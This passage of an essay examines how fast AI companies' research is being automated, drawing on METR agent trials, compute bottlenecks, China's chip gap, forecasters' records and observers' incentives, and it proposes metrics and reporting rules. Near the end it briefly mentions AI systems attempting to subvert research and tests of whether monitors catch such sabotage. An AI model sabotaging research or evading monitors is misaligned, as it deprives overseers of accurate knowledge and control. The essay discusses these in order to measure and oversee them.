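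Cotra's formula cannot represent such a ceiling, because in a Cobb-Douglas function enough labor can always make up for a shortage of compute. Economists use a more general formula when one input may run short:

pace = (½ × labor^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here labor and compute both start at 1, and ρ is negative. The further ρ is below zero, the less easily labor can replace compute. If compute stays at 1, even unlimited labor cannot raise the pace of algorithmic improvement above ½^(1/ρ). That limit is 1.26 times the starting pace when ρ = −3, 2 times when ρ = −1, and 4 times when ρ = −0.5.

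To double overall progress, algorithms probably have to improve about 2.5 times as fast. If AI labor produced that speedup at Anthropic, the limit on the speedup cannot be 1.26 or 2, but it could be 4. A limit of 4 would also change Cotra's answer, because reaching 2.5 would take 14 times the labor, rather than about six times under the formula with no limit. The company would then be closer to its limit than its recent pace suggests.

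Davidson reaches a similar conclusion without the formula. The doubling counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labor barely helps unless compute grows faster too. It does not test the moderate views that Davidson finds more plausible, in which compute limits research to several times today's pace. Even the case against the extreme view depends on AI having caused most of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Davidson names another possible explanation, that researchers were given more chips for experiments.

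Compute could also limit progress if the best ideas help much only in large training runs. Epoch AI describes a study that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In small training runs, the Transformer needed about a sixth as much compute to match the LSTM. In runs 30 times as large, it needed only one twenty-sixth as much. If the trend continued to the scale of large modern models, the reduction would be more than 20,000-fold, but that scale is about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Most of the reduction came from two changes, the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If much of what looks like steady invention comes from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, a thousand agents working nonstop would not speed it up much without bigger training runs.

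Epoch AI's reviewer leans toward expecting strong compute bottlenecks, but notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data may explain the improvement more easily than scale does, and agents could help produce better data.

Anyone who relies on a ceiling also has to say what it limits and for how long, as the Soviet uranium ore case showed. Compute is scarce, but companies keep adding more. By Kwa's calculation, if compute triples every year and has a 0.45 share in research, total research effort becomes about 1.6 times as large each year even if labor stays constant. An AI developer short of chips may therefore move more slowly than it otherwise would and still be accelerating.

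### Why haven't public records sped up?

If AI makes researchers much faster, the effect might be visible in what people achieve publicly. METR's researchers counted discoveries up to August 2026 and found that discoveries of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up too, but the researchers found that harder to measure.

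They found no clear acceleration in optimization, where people try to make an existing program or method more efficient. They followed seven long-running efforts, including the chess engine Stockfish, which has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 from better software alone and was gaining no faster in 2026. Optimization is the most relevant of the three fields to AI research, because a large part of the work inside AI companies is making training more efficient.

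One of the seven is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR researchers used the contest to compare the cost of people and agents. After interviewing two leading contestants and examining past entries, they estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, to cut the time by another 1 percent.

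The researchers then let agents based on six models work on the problem for up to five days, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a 4 percent improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 managed about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, while two older models achieved nothing that held up on retesting. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The agents achieved more than a person for the same money only on budgets below their horizons.

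These horizons are rough. If a 1 percent gain cost a person $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the agents. Chips for experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of their costs, partly because the researchers' setup was inefficient, but the human figure excluded chips. On the other hand, the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only about 50 to 60 percent of the agents' gains, and described much of their work as "fiddling with knobs".

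The contest also provides some evidence about how quickly ideas get harder to find. The labor needed for each 1 percent gain hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. If the same were true inside AI companies, Cotra would need to add little for diminishing returns. But the evidence covers only one halving of the training time in a small contest, and METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

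The agents in this test worked alone, while researchers at AI companies work with them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. They were randomly assigned to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The experiment covers one task and does not compare either group with people working without AI. Still, a gain this large between two models released in the same year would be easy to miss in tests of agents working alone.

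There are other reasons research could speed up inside a company while public records stay flat. The simplest is that companies keep better training methods secret. Outsiders may also have weaker tools, and Anthropic has said it limits how much the public version of Fable 5 helps with developing frontier models. People have spent a great deal of money using AI to find vulnerabilities, and probably far less using it to improve chess engines. The NanoGPT contest also fixes the training data, so if Epoch AI is right that much of the progress in training comes from better data, the contest leaves out one of the things AI companies may be improving fastest.

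Even a large gain on one component can have little effect on the total. Google announced in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important part of the software for training its Gemini models 23 percent faster. This reduced total training time by 1 percent.

The flat records are still some evidence against a very large uplift. Anyone could use the public models on these problems, and METR's researchers, who had expected a significant acceleration, call its absence "somewhat of a puzzle". If AI made its users ten times as productive at every kind of optimization, at least one of the seven efforts should have sped up. But the records end in August, and they provide little evidence about gains that depend on private data, newer models or large amounts of compute.

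### China as a check

China offers a rough test of how well computing power predicts progress. American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips, and outsiders can estimate the capacity of its data centers from satellite images. Many of its best models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and compare them with American ones.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined a data center in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and excluded a zone with too little cooling for AI chips, which left four buildings. They judged three of these to be running, based partly on visible water vapor and moving fans, and used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They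 estimated that the three buildings held the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect an even wider gap in chip production, with Huawei producing about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia.

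If compute triples every year, a 14-fold shortfall equals about 2.4 years of growth, or between 1.9 and 3.1 years given the uncertainty in the Horinger estimate. Someone who judged progress by computing power alone would expect Chinese models to be two or three years behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, although Amazon is an American company that can buy Nvidia's chips freely.

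The comparison is loose, mainly because Chinese companies do not depend only on chips in China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that they can use the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 by renting foreign cloud services. That is 12 times the capacity of Horinger and not far short of Colossus 2. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Chinese companies have used smuggled Nvidia chips and trained their models on the outputs of American ones. A company that learns from a rival's finished model can avoid using much of the compute the rival needed to develop it, so it may keep up without being able to lead.

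Horinger and Colossus 2 are also single sites, and Cottier and Bye do not link Kimi to Horinger or the leading American models to Colossus 2. Raschka's figure covers only released models, so the true gap is larger if American companies have better unreleased ones. The gap also depends on the measure used. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the average gap between open and closed models at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model, also Chinese, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

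None of these figures comes close to two years. Even an accurate estimate of Horinger's capacity could mislead anyone who used it to judge how advanced Chinese models are, because it leaves out rented chips, borrowed knowledge and the researchers' skill.

A better test may have begun in November 2026, when the American government and AI companies moved to cut Chinese developers off from smuggled chips, rented chips and training on American models' outputs all at once. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap between Chinese and American models could then grow to nine months. If it does, Chinese developers must have relied heavily on what they lost, though outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the chips or the outputs mattered more.

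## Who gains from alarming or reassuring views of AI progress?

Most people who estimate the pace of AI research have something to gain from the answer. METR needs access from AI companies, Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and many commentators have old forecasts to defend. The armed services had similar interests in estimates of the missile gap, but a high count of Soviet missiles was bad news for any American reader. A high estimate of AI research speed may alarm regulators and please investors, so the same company can have reasons to give either a high or a low estimate.

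An asterisk in the table marks an interest that the observers have themselves described or that is evident from their own documents. The other interests are only plausible.

| Observer | Possible gain if AI looks fast or dangerous | Possible gain if AI looks slow or safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety nonprofits | Donations from people worried about AI* | Credibility with officials who distrust alarm |
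| Evaluators | More demand for evaluations | Good relations with the companies they study* |
| Academic skeptics | More funding for research on AI | Vindication of their past statements |
| Forecasters | Vindication, if they predicted fast progress | Vindication, if they predicted slow progress; customers for human forecasts* |
| Journalists | Dramatic stories | Stories that puncture hype |
| Investors | Higher prices for shares they own | Profits from betting against those shares |
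| Government agencies | Larger budgets and powers | Less pressure to restrict a growing industry |
| AI developers | Money from investors* | Fewer rules |

### Evaluators and safety groups

METR belongs in the first two rows. It depends on donations, and it tells potential donors that the world needs early warnings about AI. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its funding therefore gives it more reason to alarm people than to reassure them.

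METR's other ties give it the opposite incentive. AI companies give METR access to their models and a significant amount of free AI use. METR's founder, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, explains that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at those companies. Some of its staff may hope to work there one day, though that is only a guess.

METR has admitted that the need for good relations affected its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, discloses that METR let companies withdraw silently, contested relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions,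 and the companies had no right to approve the report. Any careful evaluator might drop such claims, so leaving them out would be a bias only if METR kept equally weak claims that flattered the companies, which readers cannot check.

METR has also criticized a company it depends on. In May, it wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence. Anthropic still gave METR access that August.

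Outsiders should also be careful about treating each expert's opinion as independent. Ryan Greenblatt, whose skeptical articles Redwood Research published, now appears on METR's staff list alongside Ajeya Cotra. Cotra commented on a 2025 article of Greenblatt's, and Greenblatt helped with the modeling for Cotra's article on the METR assessment. Both also thank Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. People in a small field naturally read one another's drafts, which helps them catch mistakes, but agreement among these four is weaker evidence than agreement among four people who had never spoken.

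### Skeptics, forecasters and the press

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make great progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of claims about AI, called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Fast progress would damage a public skeptic's reputation, but that does not show why Marcus was wrong. Over 1,000 AI researchers were just as wrong about mathematics in a survey, and most of them had no such reputation to protect.

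Good Judgment sells the work of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. In 2026 it disputed claims that AI would soon catch up with them. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for using superforecasters and AI together rather than choosing between them. A company with this business would be expected to take that position, but it may be right. Its complaint was that another organization's blog post had left out qualifications that appeared in the full report. Readers can check that without considering anyone's motives.

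Good Judgment also thinks that journalists get excited about each new benchmark result and lose the nuance. AP's report that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as a year ago is a mild example. People have also presented Anthropic's prospectus very differently. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) led with the length of the warnings and the phrase "existential risk to humanity". A day later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger a lot. Both can be right, because most of the 90 pages could concern ordinary business risks.

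Commentators do not always follow their interests. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on reducing the risks of AI, so it might be expected to favor stories about fast progress, but its podcast host, Wiblin, prepared a piece on why experts were becoming less confident that human-level AI was near. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) calls that piece possibly the "worst-timed thing I've ever published", because the mood reversed just as the research was ending.

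Forecasters can be frank about their own records too. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) reported that AI had moved at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Other ways of averaging their original results would have given 75 or 84 percent, but they thought those methods were worse. Forecasters who want people to trust their next prediction have something to gain from candor, so their interest in defending their record does not always favor flattering scores.

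Wiblin estimates that the AI sector is investing about $600 billion in 2026, and that its data centers would need to bring in about as much revenue each year to earn a good return. Investors who own AI shares want others to believe the revenue is coming, while those betting against the shares want them to doubt it.

Government agencies could gain from either view, though their interests are hard to document. Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance in assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Both agencies would have less to do if AI looked slow and harmless. A ministry trying to attract data centers would have the opposite interest. These pressures are plausible, but they are not evidence that any agency has distorted an estimate of research speed.

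### Anthropic's two audiences

Anthropic first filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. According to Mowshowitz, the business plan centers on "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute. It therefore has a strong reason to tell investors that its research is speeding up.

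On 6 November Cotra quoted Anthropic's statement in the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The statement could be advertising, but it could also be legal caution. American shareholders can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so its lawyers have reason to include even unlikely ones. Omitting a real risk could cost Anthropic far more than warning of one that never materialized. "May imminently" also commits the company to very little, so the statement is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic was moving. But the sales motive doesn't show that the statement was false, and if it was, METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled, published the same week, would have been hard to explain.

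In August Anthropic had sounded calmer. According to Brinsa, it told the public that the speedup from AI was "not yet" a factor of two, but conceded in the private version of its report that it might be more. The public statement matched the company's central estimate and may have been true, but like the certificates about Pakistan's bomb, it left out how close that threshold was. The change from "not yet" in August to "imminently" in the prospectus suits the two audiences, although the models had also improved in between.

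Anthropic has not always tried to look harmless to governments. In March 2025 it told a White House office that it expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone. A cynic would suspect that a leading company wants to hold back its rivals, but someone who sincerely believed that slowing down alone would achieve nothing could take the same position.

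A motive for making a claim weakens the claim as evidence but does not show that it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company's research has doubled in speed, and the company then announces that it has. If the company would have announced this whether or not it was true, the reader should stay at 30 percent. If the company would announce it 90 percent of the time when it was true and 60 percent of the time when it was false, the probability rises to 39 percent. If the same claim came from a disinterested observer, who would also make it 90 percent of the time when it was true but only 10 percent of the time when it was false, the probability would rise to 79 percent. The reader should go below 30 percent only if the company were less likely to make the claim when it was true than when it was false.

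### Redactions and dismissals

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds.

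This reason is believable but also convenient for Anthropic. Anthropic would want to hide a training method that worked very well, but it might also want to hide evidence that AI had contributed less than investors hoped or more than regulators would like. An outsider can therefore infer almost nothing from the redactions about which way the hidden evidence points. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, so Anthropic did not use redaction to change the estimate of two. But the redactions did leave readers relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

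Evaluators also depend on what a company's staff will tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

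The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both sides have an interest in their own version. OpenAI needs to reassure evaluators and the public, and the researchers have reputations to protect. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether the three broke the rules, or whether the company would have fired others for the same conduct. Whichever account is right, the dismissals give other employees more reason to fear telling an evaluator about a possible safety problem, and they may wait until they are surer. That would make a company look safer from outside.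 The effect on estimates of research speed is harder to predict, because nervous staff might keep quiet about both breakthroughs and failures.

### Who expected too little?

If these interests had determined people's forecasts, safety groups and company leaders would have overestimated progress, and skeptics would have underestimated it. In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

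| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
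| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| When AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

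Todd's two test forecasts were too low, but those of most experts, superforecasters and members of the public were even lower. Todd gave the mathematical breakthrough only a 7 percent chance of happening by December 2027.

The date of the scoring favors Todd's conclusion, because in October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. For example, Todd had expected the leading AI companies to earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, and suspected in October that this was too optimistic. The questions also overlap, much as Wohlstetter's 51 missile predictions did. Four of the seven concern tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has improved most. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect so far on output and employment in the wider economy.

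Whether AI forecasts look too early or too late can depend on which ones are chosen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By 15 August, five had come due, and only one, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The other four overestimated how fast AI would progress, and three of those came from heads of AI companies. Loud predictions are usually about dramatic advances, so the ones that fail are nearly always too early. Such a list would leave out more distant forecasts, such as a researcher's survey answer of "2054".

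### Incentives, caution or difficulty?

Incentives explain the pattern poorly. Members of the public had nothing to sell and no record to defend, yet their forecasts were among the least accurate. Good Judgment might lose customers if AI became a better forecaster, but that can hardly explain why superforecasters underestimated AI revenue.

Company leaders erred in the direction that suited them, but they came fairly close, perhaps because they could see unreleased models. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it usually took six to 18 months. That delay can be substantial, but the group with the strongest financial motive was still more accurate than most people who had none.

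Caution explains more of the error in Todd's forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether AI would continue at the faster pace of 2024 or return to the older, slower one, and Todd often forecast a result halfway between. This is a sensible way to limit the error on one question, but when the faster trend continued, all the forecasts that depended on it were too low. Todd also remembers that many readers accused the March 2025 article of buying into company hype. Forecasters who expect that reaction have a reason to lower their numbers, though Todd does not mention doing so.

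The questions were hard to forecast, but not impossible. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of forecasts for five benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Todd, in a rushed forecast that August, expected a lower score than the survey's median even for 2026. Participants were also about right or fairly close on three other benchmarks, but on Cybench they expected 62 percent and models scored 82 percent.

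Part of Todd's mistake was not fully appreciating that, with steady progress, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. Scores have to level off near the top of a test, so the usual formula for a model's chance of success is a better guide there. FrontierMath scores rose from 2 to 40.7 percent during 2025. If ability had kept rising at the same rate, the formula would give about 91 percent after nine more months, close to the actual 94. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24 percent around the start of 2025, and the same calculation starting from 24 gives only 55 percent. Forecasters who extrapolated perfectly would still have disagreed widely because they chose different starting points, though all of their forecasts would have been closer to the actual score than 32 percent.

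### A safety researcher against an alarming forecast

*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt's 2025 article for Redwood Research, also reaches a conclusion that interests would not predict. Redwood works on AI safety and might gain from alarm. Greenblatt thinks that society is badly unprepared for powerful AI, and that it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Yet the article gives Anthropic's forecast only about a 6 percent chance of coming true.

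Greenblatt first made Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" precise enough to test. The AI would have to be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, along with most other white-collar work that people can do remotely. If AI is obviously incapable of any of this by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for making a forecast but wished it had also published earlier milestones. The article did not argue that Anthropic was exaggerating to attract investors.

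Since Anthropic had not proposed interim milestones, Greenblatt did so by compressing the *AI 2027* timeline to 60 percent of its length. To reach powerful AI by March 2027, the company's research engineers would need to work 1.8 times as fast by March 2026 and about five times as fast by September. By then, AI would also be completing most engineering tasks that take a person many months.

Whether AI is ahead of Greenblatt's schedule so far depends on the milestone. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March and about a twelvefold gain by October, which is well ahead of the schedule if those reports are accurate. But AI appears to be far behind the schedule on the length of tasks it can complete. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35 percent of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. The schedule called for tasks of many months, and that gap is too large to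 be explained by the difference between the two companies.

Greenblatt's main argument has also held up only in part. It relied on METR's past trend, which projected that AI would complete three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time at the end of 2026. According to Todd, AI reached that level in April. The trend was too slow, but a forecast based on it could still correctly predict that full automation will not come by mid-2027.

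If powerful AI arrives by the deadline, that will be stronger evidence for Anthropic's forecast than its failure to arrive would be for Greenblatt's. Greenblatt put the probability at 6 percent and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50 percent. Arrival would therefore favor Anthropic's forecast by 50 to 6, or more than eight to one, while failure to arrive would favor Greenblatt's by only 94 to 50, or less than two to one.

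## What reduces these errors?

People can score Greenblatt's forecast in July 2027 because it gives a probability and a deadline. Most remedies for bad estimates have been tested much less thoroughly, and one that intelligence agencies promote has done poorly in trials.

### Listing rival explanations

Richards Heuer devised the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. The analyst makes a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. They mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and favor the explanation with the least evidence against it. An American government handbook for analysts lists the method, and a British one features it prominently.

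*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate and less consistent with one another. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the 50 analysts in the same experiment had reasoned. Those using ACH skipped some of its steps and were less likely to consider how common each possibility was to begin with. There was mixed evidence on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor what one already believes.

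In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. The ACH group again did no better than people who used no particular technique. In a 2019 experiment, Martha Whitesmith found no reduction in confirmation bias from ACH. These trials are few, but none found that ACH made probability judgments more accurate.

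The method can mislead analysts. Suppose 95 of every 100 secret enrichment plants use centrifuges and five use calutrons. Observers see an enormous electricity supply, which is three times as likely at a calutron plant. The table now has evidence against centrifuges and none against calutrons, so the analyst favors calutrons. But the odds of calutrons have risen only from 5:95 to 15:95, which is a probability of about 14 percent. Analysts who fill in the table one item at a time may also fail to notice that several reports come from the same source.

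The experimenters told participants which hypotheses to consider, so they did not test the step that matters most against mirror imaging, which is coming up with the hypotheses. Before the inspections at Tarmiya, planners were deciding whether the site was a missile factory or a centrifuge plant, and a careful table of only those two hypotheses would not have led them to calutrons. If the table had included calutrons, even a 14 percent chance of finding them would have been a good reason to look for large magnets. Analysts can therefore use the list of hypotheses to decide what to look for, then judge how likely each one is with ordinary probability.

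People with different experience can suggest possibilities that analysts have missed. John Googin recognized Iraq's calutrons because he had worked at the American plant that used them. But outsiders help less when organizers choose them for sharing the same view, as happened with Team B. The evidence comes mostly from cases like these, and people remember the outsiders who were right.

There is better evidence for combining judgments mathematically. Mandel and colleagues first corrected each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly. For example, if an analyst gives three rival explanations 60, 40 and 20 percent, the total is 120 percent, and a simple correction scales them to 50, 33 and 17. The researchers then averaged the corrected figures across analysts. Together the two steps cut the average error by 61 percent without changing how anyone reasoned. But averaging cancels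 only the mistakes that analysts don't share. If every analyst had believed that the Soviets were short of uranium, their average would have been wrong too.

### Three numbers instead of one

In 1958 American analysts explained in footnotes that their figure of 500 Soviet missiles was not a forecast, but readers still took it as one. A safer format would list separately the most a program could produce, what the analyst expects it to produce, and the evidence that anyone is using the capacity. A minister could then at least see what was missing and ask about it. For Soviet ICBMs in August 1958, the maximum would have been 500 by 1961 or 1962. The analysts had given no separate figure for expected production, and they had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy the missiles.

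The September 1961 estimate contained something close to all three entries, and its forecast was much more accurate. That improvement probably came mostly from satellite photographs, so it is weak evidence for the format. The format alone would not have prevented the uranium error, because the analysts had already noticed that the calcium order did not fit their ore estimate. When analysts assume that a shortage limits a program, they also need to write down in advance what evidence would persuade them that the limit is wrong.

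### Rewarding honest probabilities

An analyst who expects blame for a miss may report a 60 percent chance of a threat they privately consider 10 percent likely. The Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, discourages this. By the analyst's own beliefs, reporting 60 percent has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.4² + 0.9 × 0.6² = 0.34, while reporting 10 percent has one of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The honest answer has the lowest expected penalty, whether the analyst is tempted to alarm people or reassure them.

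Scoring forecasts works only if analysts care more about their scores than about blame. One famous miss can end a career, even though one forecast among 200 hardly changes an average score. Managers would have to use the scores when they decide on promotions.

The Canadian unit that recorded its probabilities shows that an agency can score its own forecasts. Scoring them revealed that the analysts were too cautious, which nobody could have measured from words like "probably". The unit had no comparison group, so its good results do not prove that writing down numbers made the analysts more accurate. Secret weapons programs provide few outcomes to score, so forecasters would also need to predict smaller events, such as the next test flight or the startup of a reactor.

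Published dissents are also more useful when they include probabilities. Readers of the 2002 Iraq estimate could see that some officials disagreed, but not whether those officials thought a nuclear program was 40 percent likely or 5 percent likely.

It also helps to separate the forecast from the decision that depends on it. Anthropic, for example, estimates its own pace of progress and also judges whether that pace has crossed the threshold in its safety policy. An estimator with no stake in whether the threshold has been crossed could publish a figure with a margin of error and leave the decision to others. The case for this separation is an argument about incentives, and a trial would be hard to arrange.

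### Fourteen ways to measure AI research automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Ten relate fairly directly to research speed.

| Metric | Error it could help correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Underrating what agents can do | Tests are tidier than real research |
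| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Treating an agent as a human colleague | Expensive, and results depend on the tasks |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Inferring progress from the number of chips | The cause of a gain remains unclear |
| Staff surveys | Assuming that AI helps all teams equally | Answers are subjective |
| Researchers' time by activity | Picturing a laboratory without agents | Time spent is not output |
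| AI's role in major decisions | Assuming that people still do all the planning | Staff may understate it |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Counting everything agents produce as useful | Reviewers miss some defects |
| Number and performance of researchers | Assuming that a stable headcount means stable output | Hiring also depends on funding |
| Division of compute among activities | Assuming that all chips go to research | Companies consider it highly sensitive |
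| Compute as a share of research spending | Missing a shift from people to machines | Chip prices also affect it |

The other four mainly concern oversight. They cover tests of whether monitors would catch sabotage, tests for misaligned behavior, records of real attempts by AI to subvert research, and lists of what agents may do without approval.

Records of how researchers spend their time would help with Kwa's estimate of uplift from code, because they would show how much time researchers now spend coding. But they could not show what share of their time researchers spent coding before AI, and the estimate depends most on that share. Companies that want a baseline for the next change have to start measuring before it happens.

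Figures on how a company divides its compute could help test Davidson's suggestion that extra chips for experiments might explain Anthropic's speedup. Since rivals could learn a lot from such figures, Chan and colleagues suggest reporting them confidentially to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect secrets but could hide a speedup at one company.

Several of the metrics are easy to misread on their own. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff, so compute is 80 percent of its research spending. If chips become 50 percent more expensive, the share rises to 86 percent without any new automation. An increase in the share of the company's chips that run agents internally would be better evidence of automation.

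Chan and colleagues also warn that most of these metrics record automation that has already happened, and that a small change in a metric can precede a large change in speed. If AI does 95 percent of a project's work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project can go at most 20 times as fast as before. If AI's share rises to 99 percent, the limit becomes 100 times. An outsider who saw the rise of four percentage points might not realize that the limit had increased fivefold.

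### Reports on unreleased models

Outsiders usually date AI progress by model releases, which can distort its apparent pace. Suppose a company starts using two models internally 12 months apart, and releases the first after six months and the second after one. Outsiders see only seven months between them and conclude that research is speeding up. These delays vary in practice. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it.

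Under one proposal, developers would report to regulators on their riskiest internal models at least every three months. If a new model or an incident seriously undermined a developer's earlier case for safety, the developer would have to submit a full update within 14 days. These dated reports would let regulators measure the pace of research without waiting for releases. California and New York already require large developers to report on risks from internal use every three months or on "another reasonable schedule", but let the developers decide most of what the reports contain.

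Some of the proposed contents would help check for capacity errors. Developers would report how much compute went to experiments that AI designed and coded, and how much went to experiments that people did. They would also compare spending on agents with researchers' salaries. In staff surveys, they would record how long people took to answer each question, since very quick answers may be careless.

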